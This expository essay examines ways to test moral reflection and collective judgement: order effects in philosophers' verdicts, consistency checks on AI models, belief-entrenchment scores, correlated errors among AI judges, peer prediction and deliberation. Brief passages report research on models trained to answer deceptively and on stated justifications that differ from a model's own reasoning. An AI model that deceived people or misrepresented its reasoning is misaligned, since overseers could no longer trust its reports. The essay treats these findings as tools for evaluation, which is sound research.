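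Suppose a moral system consists of yes-or-no answers to ten questions, which makes 1,024 possible systems, and suppose the answers to three of the questions logically settle the other seven. Then only eight systems are consistent. If one of the systems is true, it must be among these eight, because truths can't contradict one another. Checking for consistency therefore rules out 1,016 false systems but doesn't help in choosing among the remaining eight. People who revise their views until they are consistent will always end up with one of those eight, so their consistency is no evidence that they chose the right one.

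### Changing the order or the wording

The easiest test is to show people the same cases in a different order. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) did this with professional philosophers, using several well-known puzzles. In one, a runaway boxcar will kill five people. Someone can save them by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person, or by pushing a person into its path. Of the philosophers who read the pushing case first, 73% rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who read the switching case first. Other academics' answers shifted by about as much.

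The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Among philosophers who read the switching case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the pushing case first. If this effect is real, a philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium could end up with a different principle because of which case they read first.

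Many philosophers had hoped that training would protect them. This *expertise defence* began as a reply to experiments on ordinary people. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, quotes Williamson's comparison with physics, where nobody expects researchers to stop work because untrained undergraduates are bad at laboratory experiments. Jesper Ryberg objects that moral philosophers, unlike mathematicians and chess players, rarely find out whether their intuitions were right. Rini replies that Ryberg's requirements for expertise are too strict, because they would also rule out expertise in physics, medicine and law.

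Even if moral expertise is possible, it doesn't seem to prevent order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect in a larger 2015 experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, described in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The effect was not measurably smaller in this group, or among philosophers who said they knew the puzzles, had expertise on them, or already had a stable opinion.

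| Who judged, and what | Rated equivalent, switching case first | Rated equivalent, switching case second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, pushing and switching | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, dropping someone through a trapdoor and switching | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers specialising in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% |

The specialists shifted by 30 percentage points and the other philosophers by 10, but there were only 99 specialists, so the difference could be due to chance.

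Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a policy with a guaranteed result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would die, compared with 32% when they stated how many would be saved.

Not every such change is a mistake, because people can learn something from the first case that bears on the second. Most of the philosophers already knew the boxcar puzzle, though. Someone might also read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". But if that explained the effect, the wording should have had the same influence when it came second, and instead people's answers moved closer to an even split.

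The effect on principles did not reappear in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order and 62% after seeing them in the other. So there is much stronger evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts about cases than that it changes which principles they endorse.

Philosophical training may make people's judgements less sensitive to some kinds of wording. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested laypeople and philosophers on five cases. In one, Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while philosophers' answers showed no clear effect. But across all five cases, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Horvath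 and Wiegmann think that any defence of expertise will have to consider each effect separately, since nobody can predict without experiments which ones philosophers will resist.

A judgement can stay the same whatever order the cases come in and still be wrong. On a seven-point scale of badness, participants in 2015 rated switching 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Their rating of pushing barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. Some philosophers think it is right to push one person to save five, and if they are right, the steadier judgement was the mistaken one.

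### Checking logic and probabilities

Some questions also have answers that must be consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this to find mistakes in AI systems whose answers people can't grade. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

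The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect either side's chance of winning. Yet in one example, doing so changed the program's estimate of that chance by 69 percentage points. Large errors were rare, but a beginner could recognise them, so checks that we understand can expose errors even in a system far more skilled than we are.

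Next they tested forecasts by GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried to fix one fault by telling the model to consider each question together with its opposite.

| What must hold | Strong violations | Strong violations after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
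| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Chance of A given B × chance of B = chance of B given A × chance of A | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The repair fixed the fault it targeted but didn't help with the others. A developer who trains a system to pass known checks should therefore keep some different checks in reserve. Searching deliberately for failures also helps. In chess, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

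The experiment closest to ethics used bail decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects and then changed them to make the suspects' crimes more or less serious. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. We can see that this is a mistake without a theory of justice. Designers could write similar pairs of cases about experiments on pigs. A panel that forbids an experiment shouldn't permit a version that is more painful but otherwise identical.

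In ethics, people often disagree about which answers have to match. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will rate pushing a person in front of a trolley differently from switching its track, without being inconsistent. Designers of consistency tests therefore need to use rules that people on both sides accept, and to agree on them before seeing any verdicts.

Someone who gives animal pain no weight at all would pass the test about painful experiments, because they would permit every version.

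### Looking for predictable drift

Rational people can expect to change their minds, but they can't expect to change them in a particular direction. If they knew that an inquiry would leave them more confident, they would already have a reason to be more confident. In probability theory this is the *martingale property*:

current belief = the average of all possible later beliefs, each weighted by its probability

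Suppose Ana is 60% sure that experiments on pigs are wrong, and thinks there is an 80% chance that a month of reading will make her 75% sure. Since 0.8 × 75% is already 60%, the remaining 20% chance must be of ending up 0% sure. If she expects to reach 75% whatever she reads, she should be 75% sure now.

So if a process regularly moves people from 60% to 75%, there is a fault somewhere, and designers can discover this without knowing whether the experiments are wrong. The drift alone doesn't show where the fault is. The reading may be one-sided, or people may have been too cautious at the start, in which case the move to 75% is an improvement. One remedy is to tell new participants where earlier ones ended up. Those who trust the process can then move at once, and the others can ask why people keep moving in the same direction.

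He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the idea into a measurement for AI systems. They recorded how strongly a model favoured an answer before and after it reasoned, then fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will move 5 points further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 30%. A positive score means the model tends to strengthen whatever it already leaned towards, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. The invented figures below show what the score can and can't detect.

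| Pattern | Average end for beliefs starting at 40% | Starting at 60% | Starting at 80% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs move both ways and balance out | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0 |
| Entrenchment | 38% | 60% | 82% | 0.1 |
| Every belief rises by 15 points | 55% | 75% | 95% | 0 |
| Dogma, in which no belief moves | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0 |

The score misses the third pattern, which is Ana's problem, because a steady push in one direction changes the constant in the equation and leaves the slope at zero. We would expect the same pattern from an AI adviser that always favoured one side, so designers should examine the constant as well. The dogmatist passes both tests, because the slope and the constant are both zero for someone who never changes their mind.

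He and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, to forecast events, respond to opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decide whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model rated the belief expressed at each step of their reasoning.

When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for questions of value. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could build up over a long argument. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average across all subjects, from 0.075 with no special instruction to 0.072.

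Debate between two copies of a model did better, though mainly on forecasts, where none of the 18 scores was clearly different from zero. On questions of value, 17 of the 18 scores were positive, but only four were clearly above zero.

The further the entrenchment score was from zero, the worse the forecasts' Brier score tended to be. This is evidence against the harmless explanation that the models were simply too cautious in their first sentences. At an entrenchment score of zero, forecasts made by step-by-step reasoning were slightly better than answering 50% every time, and at 0.04 they were worse. He and colleagues could not show the same link for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard. For questions of value, where entrenchment was greatest, nobody can check whether it made the answers worse.

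### Rerunning the reflection

A long reflection would present people with hundreds of arguments, which they would have to consider in some order. A comment in a 2013 forum thread, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, raises the possibility that one person has several equilibria, depending on that order. They might also have none, and keep changing position indefinitely as they revisit arguments.

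For an ideal reasoner, the order of the arguments makes no difference. Suppose the odds that experiments on pigs are wrong start at 3 to 2, and that one argument doubles the odds while an independent one divides them by three. The reasoner ends at even odds whichever argument comes first. Real people may use the first argument to judge the second, and dismiss an objection that would have convinced them if they had heard it first.

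Designers can test for this by running the same reflection several times:

1. Divide the arguments into a few blocks, such as pain, medical benefits, rights and precedents. Four blocks can go in 24 orders.
2. Assign groups to the orders at random, with several groups for each order.
3. Record each group's final verdict and its reasons.
4. Compare how often two groups reach the same verdict when their orders match and when they differ.

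The fourth step separates the effect of order from ordinary variation. If groups match 90% of the time under the same order and 60% under different orders, the order has a large influence. If they match 60% of the time either way, order doesn't explain the disagreement, but the match rate is still close to the 50% expected if both groups chose at random between two verdicts.

People remember the first run, so testing each order requires new people. An AI system can restart from exactly the same state, which makes thousands of runs possible. However, Shao's AI groups agreed far more readily than the people they replaced.

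Some orders of presenting the material are better than others. It makes sense to learn what happens in a laboratory before discussing whether to allow it, and a group that heard the facts last may have reached a worse verdict. But designers should choose the preferred order before they know which verdict it produces. If several sensible orders produce different verdicts, realists will take that as proof that at least one verdict is mistaken, though others need not.

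Reordering the arguments can't correct errors that all the runs share. If everyone starts out certain that animals have no rights, or if the organisers leave out the best argument on one side, all 24 orders may lead to the same wrong conclusion.

### Facing new objections

Designers can also challenge a finished verdict with objections that its supporters haven't prepared for. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, automated this for nine AI models and 200 moral dilemmas chosen because they have no obvious answer. The procedure has four phases:

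1. A model gives a verdict. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to it separate from the justification it gives afterwards.
2. A judging model identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy, and writes out the standard critical questions for that type so that they fit the dilemma.
3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judging models score the answers on whether the claims are believable, whether they are relevant, and whether together they give enough reason for the conclusion.

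For example, if a model defended experiments on pigs by pointing to future treatments, it might face questions about how likely the treatments are and whether it left out any bad consequences of the experiments. A model that appealed to a rule would face different questions. Neither model has to accept the other's moral theory to do well.

The models generally defended themselves well. They failed mostly because their reasons were too weak to support the conclusion. The procedure also identified defences that contradicted themselves or relied on false premises. Weak defences tended to contain more hedging. Perhaps the models hedged because they had little to say, but the judges may also have marked down honest uncertainty. Designers should find out which before they reward high scores, since this could train models to sound surer than they are.

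For every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning on at least 20% of dilemmas. The reasoning was also easier to defend than the justification. People who read only the justification would often be assessing a different argument from the one the model had used to decide.

A model that changes its verdict under questioning may be responding to a good objection or giving way to pressure. One that never retracts could be right or could be unresponsive to good objections. Henselmans and colleagues therefore recorded each position's stability but left it out of the quality scores. Designers could learn more by adapting the control that Trouche and colleagues used, and presenting each sound objection alongside a copy with one essential step broken. A model that retracts equally often for both is responding to pressure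 rather than to the objection.

A false verdict can pass all of these tests if its defender argues well enough. One model might argue from welfare that the experiments are permissible, and another might argue from rights that they are wrong. Both could answer every critical question and earn full marks.

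## Deciding when agreement is evidence

If two models can defend opposite verdicts on pig experiments and both earn full marks, people will look for some other sign of which one is right, and an obvious one is how many judges accept each verdict. If 90 out of 100 careful judges conclude that the experiments are wrong, that seems to be a reason to believe it, though how good a reason depends on how the judges came to agree.

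### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. There are two possible answers, and one of them is correct whatever the group decides.
2. Every judge has the same chance, p, of choosing the correct one.
3. p is greater than 50%.
4. The judges are independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the chance that another is.

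For an odd number of judges, N, the chance that the majority is right is

sum of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of N. This chance rises with N and approaches certainty. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, also state the reverse. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority worse, and in the end it is almost certain to be wrong.

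| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.1% |

Suppose each judge is as good at recognising true claims as false ones. If judges are right 60% of the time, one judge's approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while approval by a majority of 101 judges has a ratio of nearly 50. If they are right 45% of the time, the majority's approval is evidence that a claim is false.

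We can find out whether people are more likely to be right than wrong about a factual question by testing them on similar ones. We can't do this for a moral question, and a large majority looks the same in either case. Most free people in a slave-owning society may have been more likely to be wrong than right about slavery, in which case a bigger vote would only have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

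The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem requires only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the decision process. The theorem therefore doesn't require moral realism, and a constructivist can use it if society settled the standard before the vote. But someone who thinks the vote itself makes an answer right can't use it, because on that view there is no right answer before the vote for the judges to identify.

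### Judges who make the same mistakes

A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other, but it doesn't make them independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, jurors who never speak to one another may still have heard the same lying witness or sat in the same hot room. People judging a moral question share a language and often a religion or a school curriculum. If Street is right about evolution, all humans share an influence that might have nothing to do with moral truth.

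When judges share misleading evidence, adding more judges improves the majority's accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on the fifth of questions where the available evidence is misleading. Each judge is then right 62% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would imply that the majority of a large enough panel is almost always right. But the majority of a huge panel will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

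One influential person can have a similar effect. Grofman and colleagues describe a group whose members think for themselves 80% of the time and follow an opinion leader the other 20%. The leader is right 60% of the time, and so are the members when they think for themselves. When the leader is right, each of the others has a 68% chance of being right, so a large group almost always gets the answer. When the leader is wrong, that chance falls to 48%, and a large group almost always errs. The group is therefore right about 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone.

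Survey statisticians summarise the loss with a formula from Leslie Kish:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. If r is 0.2, then 100 judges provide as much evidence as 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five, independent ones. A million judges would also be equivalent to about five, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

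An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a majority's accuracy from the effective number of independent judges. For 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the majority's accuracy from 98% to roughly 67%, and its likelihood ratio from nearly 50 to about 2. This is only a rough guide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, because that also depends on which judges err together. A mistake shared by the whole panel can affect the vote quite differently from one confined to a small bloc.

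### Agreement between AI models

Bentham's Bulldog proposes trusting whatever several lines of AI systems converge on. This plan has the same problem, because developers train most models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time instead of 91%.

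This test counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. People's errors also overlapped, though less than the models' did. Kohli's effective numbers for humans ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions.

Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better, and compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

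| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, yet together they provided less evidence than one and a half independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that the mistakes of more accurate models tend to overlap more. More capable future systems may therefore be right more often, but when they are wrong, there may be no disagreement among them to reveal it.

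Adding the small models doubled the effective number of independent judges, because they rarely made the same errors as the large ones. The eleven models still voted slightly less accurately than the best three. A designer who recruits unusual judges for their independence should therefore check that they are also competent.

Most of a panel can choose a tempting wrong answer even when at least one member chooses the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

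Every correlation above came from comparing the models' answers with an answer key. Moral questions have no such key, so nobody can calculate r for them. Assuming that r is the same as on legal or scientific questions again raises the problem of carrying results over from one kind of question to another.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) extend the consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues used. They show two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, we know they share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those pairs they also accept the true one. The check detects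 those six shared errors. It misses the other four, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without a key we can't distinguish this from both models being right.

In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report for models' written answers, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and a reader could have proved from contradictions alone that at least 11% were false. Choosing models from different families helped little. In one set of measurements taken from the models' internal activity, this choice lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

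A designer could write similar pairs about the pigs, such as "This experiment would be worse on a dog than on a pig" and "This experiment would be no worse on a dog than on a pig". These statements contradict each other, so if two models each accept both, they share a mistake. But if the models consistently favour dogs, they might share a prejudice that the check wouldn't find.

Too little dissent is another warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent judges should disagree. If 20 independent judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but two or more judges will dissent on about 61% of questions. If 20 judges this accurate hardly ever disagree, they are probably not independent, unless the questions are very easy. Sasahara and colleagues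 also note that unanimous votes look the same whether the panel is right or wrong.

Developers could test convergence more directly by removing every argument for a moral conclusion, and every statement of it, from one model's training text and seeing whether the model still reaches that conclusion. This would be expensive and hard to do thoroughly, but agreement from that model would be stronger evidence than agreement from ten more models trained on the unfiltered text.

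### Rewarding honest answers without an answer key

If the majority of a class is usually right, a teacher can mark a true-or-false exam without knowing the answers. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem that how often a student agrees with the majority is then a good guide to how much that student knows. The method fails if the whole class learned from a textbook with a mistake, because a student who noticed the mistake loses marks. The method also tempts students to write what they expect the others to write.

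The economist Dražen Prelec designed a way to remove that temptation, the *Bayesian truth serum*, and published it in *Science* in 2004. It works like this:

1. Everyone gives their own answer.
2. Everyone also predicts what share of the group will give each answer.
3. Each answer earns an information score, ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share), where the average is a geometric mean.
4. Each person earns a prediction score, which is the sum, over all the answers, of actual share × ln(predicted share ÷ actual share). The best possible score is zero, for a perfect prediction.
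5. A person's total is the sum of the two scores.

Suppose 100 people say whether experiments on pigs are wrong. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 35% of the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 25% for "yes" and 74% for "no". The score for answering "yes" is therefore ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47, and the score for answering "no" is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.74), or about −0.20. The prediction scores are about −0.01 for those who said yes and −0.10 for those who said no.

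"Yes" wins because it is more common than the group expected, even though most people said no. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do. Someone who sincerely thinks the experiments are wrong should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many will say so, which makes "yes" that person's best answer. Prelec proved that in a large group whose members reason from the same starting assumptions, nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

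Prelec later worked with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy on using surprisingly common answers to find the truth. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it's Harrisburg also tend to know that others will get it wrong, so the correct answer is more common than the group predicted. In ethics, the view of an abolitionist minority might also have been more common than predicted, but so might the view of a small sect whose doctrine hardly anyone else had heard of.

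*Peer prediction* is the wider family of methods to which the truth serum belongs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use one of them to evaluate and train AI models. Each round has three roles. A *source* gives an answer, an *expert* reads it and uses it to predict what a *target* answered, and the source earns

ln(probability of the target's answer after reading the source) − ln(probability before)

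Suppose Cara, the expert, thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben answered yes. After reading Ana's answer, she raises this to 80%, and Ben did answer yes. Ana scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47. If Ana had misled Cara into lowering the probability to 30%, Ana would have scored −0.51. Well-informed sources score well because they can often guess where other people will go wrong, but a badly informed source can't teach the expert what a better-informed target knows.

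Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it toward answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert used in the scoring was a model with only 0.135 billion parameters, far too weak to judge the answers itself. This method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

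Deception was easier to detect when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. A weak expert depends on what a model tells it, so a lie damages its predictions, and lowers the model's score, more than it would with an expert that could nearly solve the problem alone.

The results were much weaker in the subjects closest to ethics. Across subdivisions of mathematics, the correlation between models' scores and their accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so the less accurate answers there tended to score higher.

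The number of deceptive participants also matters. In one test with four participants, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it could not correct a mistake that everyone shares. Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is the best strategy under certain conditions, but "honestly" here means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. If everyone sincerely believes something false, each person's answer still helps to predict the others', and the formula doesn't compare any answer with the world. The truth serum has the same limit. If every judge thinks the experiments are permissible and predicts that everyone will say so, all the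 scores are exactly zero, and they would also be zero if every judge thought and predicted the opposite.

These methods are still useful in a long reflection because they can discourage people and AI systems from saying what they think the organisers want to hear. A designer who collects sincere opinions also has to find out whether those opinions are correct.

### Agreement after discussion

Discussion spreads evidence among a group's members, which usually makes them better judges, but it also makes them more likely to share a mistake. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, measured the overall effect on small groups that voted on whether political and general-knowledge statements were true. Chatting before the vote made groups more accurate on statements that individuals tended to get wrong, and less accurate on those they tended to get right. When discussion overturns a majority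 view on a moral question, we don't know whether individuals tend to get that question right or wrong.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in Colorado to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Half the groups came from Boulder, a liberal city, and half from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. After talking, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, a shift psychologists call *group polarisation*. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before.

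People's anonymous answers changed too, so they weren't just conforming in public. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members hear favour that side, and members grow more confident when others agree with them. Groups in Colorado Springs discussed the same questions and moved the opposite way from those in Boulder, which is good evidence that where a group started mattered more than which side was right. Someone who saw only Boulder might have mistaken its growing agreement for progress. Designers can test for the same effect by running a reflection with groups that lean in opposite directions.

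The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polls* partly to avoid this problem. Organisers recruit a random sample of the population, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and mix people with different views in small groups with trained moderators. Participants question experts from competing sides and fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the event. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus. In 2019, just over 500 American voters took part in a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most.

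Nobody had to agree, so this convergence owes less to pressure or bargaining than a jury's verdict does. It may reflect what people learned, but moving towards the middle brings people closer to the truth only if the truth is there. In 1850, a compromise between slaveholders and abolitionists would still have left people enslaved. The organisers also chose the briefing materials, which could have influenced the result. To test this, they could give two random samples different but equally defensible briefings. If the samples reached different views, the choice of briefing would explain part of the result.

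Discussion can also help people agree about what they disagree about, and that matters because a majority can contradict itself. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, retells an example from the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to decide whether parliament should have two chambers. Three groups of roughly equal size held these views:

| | Stabilising the regime is desirable | Two chambers would stabilise it | France should have two chambers |
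|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionaries | No | Yes | No |
| Moderates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radicals | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group was consistent, but two-thirds of the members accepted each premise and two-thirds rejected the conclusion that followed from the premises. A panel on the pigs could contradict itself in the same way, and whoever decided whether it voted on the premises or the conclusion would also decide the outcome. One remedy is to require more than a two-thirds majority for every claim, which rules out contradictions in cases like this one but leaves many questions undecided. List suggests that good discussion may help by leading people to positions that can be ordered along a single scale, such as left to right, so that majority views are consistent.

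### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI system that looks for agreement directly. They described it in *Science* in 2024 and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who tied the validity of norms to free agreement. It follows these steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
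2. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected minority criticisms as well as the majority's opinion.

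This is good evidence that the system finds wording people will endorse, which is what its designers built it to do. People write privately and never meet, so they face little social pressure. But the second model selects drafts by how much support they will win, so it will choose a false statement with broad appeal over a true one that annoys people. The acceptance rates in the two-rate filter could therefore rise for both true and false statements.

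Vague wording is another way to win support. People who would permit an experiment on pigs and people who would forbid it could both endorse "Experiments on animals need a strong justification". To find out whether a group has really agreed, designers could ask each member privately about a few specific experiments. If the answers are as divided as they were at the start, the members have agreed only on the wording.

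Researchers could also run the system on factual questions that most people get wrong and check whether the winning statement repeats the common mistake. Even if it does, the system could still be valuable in politics, where a compromise that nobody feels forced into may help people accept a law as legitimate.

### Whether disagreement counts against moral truth

People have argued about ethics for thousands of years and still disagree about much of it. Some philosophers take this as evidence that there is no moral truth to find. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines the Convergence Thesis as the claim that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements are fundamental or intractable. Defenders of the thesis include J. L. Mackie, who rejected realism, and Michael Smith, who expected rational people to agree in the end.

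Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, finds that many arguments from moral disagreement against realism fail quickly. The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we don't, which shows only that somebody was wrong. People also worry that it is arrogant to tell another culture that its morals are mistaken. It may be, but that is a reason to be tactful and has no bearing on whether the culture is mistaken.

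A more serious version appeals to the best explanation of why moral opinions vary. If they varied because people perceived the same facts more or less clearly, we might expect less variation. Instead, they vary roughly as they would if people simply absorbed the outlook of their society. Enoch argues that realists have no reason to think they can't meet this challenge. They can point, for instance, to slaveholders' financial interest in thinking that slavery was permissible.

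Realists can also try to reduce the disagreement they need to explain. Two people who disagree about the pigs may have the same values but different beliefs about what the experiments achieve. But *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* objects that realists who rely on this reply are committed to widespread agreement about values, which doesn't exist.

In *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), McGrath sees no reason to accept the debate's underlying assumption that moral realism implies that rational, informed people would agree about morality. On her view, realists are committed only to trivial convergence. For example, if being fully informed includes knowing the moral facts, fully informed people agree about those facts by definition. If it includes only the non-moral facts, someone could know all of them, reason without error and still be wrong about morality, like the person in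 Kelly and McGrath's example who is convinced that we must occasionally kill at random.

This reply protects realism, but if rational people might never agree about what is wrong, we need some other reason to think that they all mean the same thing by "wrong". *Normative realism* examines this difficulty. The reply also leaves realists with less reason to expect that a long reflection will end in agreement, or to think that the people who remain outside an agreement are the ones who are mistaken.

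Hassan argues that convergence wouldn't automatically support realism, because it can also have explanations that don't involve moral facts. For example, a conquering empire or a global entertainment industry could spread one morality around the world whether or not it was true. AI systems that give a billion people similar advice could do so faster.

The same arithmetic applies to agreement and disagreement. Suppose we think people would have a 60% chance of agreeing after long reflection if realism is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. Agreement would then multiply the odds of realism by 1.2, and continued disagreement would multiply them by 0.8. Someone who follows McGrath and thinks realism makes agreement no more likely should use the same probability in both cases, and then neither outcome is evidence about realism. A realist can't consistently dismiss centuries of human disagreement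 and then treat agreement among AI systems as a sign that moral truth exists.

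## Testing a method against past changes in moral opinion

In 1780, nobody could have checked a verdict on slavery, just as we can't check one on the pigs now. Today almost everyone agrees that slavery is wrong, so past disputes like this one may give us answers to test a method against. Designers could take a moral question that people once disputed and now consider settled, give a method only what was available before opinion changed, and see whether it reaches today's view. Investors do something similar, called *backtesting*, when they try out a trading rule on old share prices.

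### Setting up a moral backtest

A designer could run one like this:

1. Choose a question and a date, such as whether Britain should abolish slavery, in 1780.
2. Remove everything written after that date from the material the method can use.
3. Give the method the best arguments that each side had at the time.
4. Record its verdict, its confidence and its reasons.
5. Do the same for many other questions, and compare the verdicts with today's views.

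The test questions have to include reforms that people now reject. If a designer tests only abolition, votes for women and the end of judicial torture, a method that endorses every proposed reform will get a perfect score. Suppose the test instead has ten reforms that lasted and ten that people came to regret. A method that endorses all 20 has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it endorses lasting and regretted reforms at the same rate. A method that endorses eight of the lasting reforms and two of the regretted ones has a ratio of 4.

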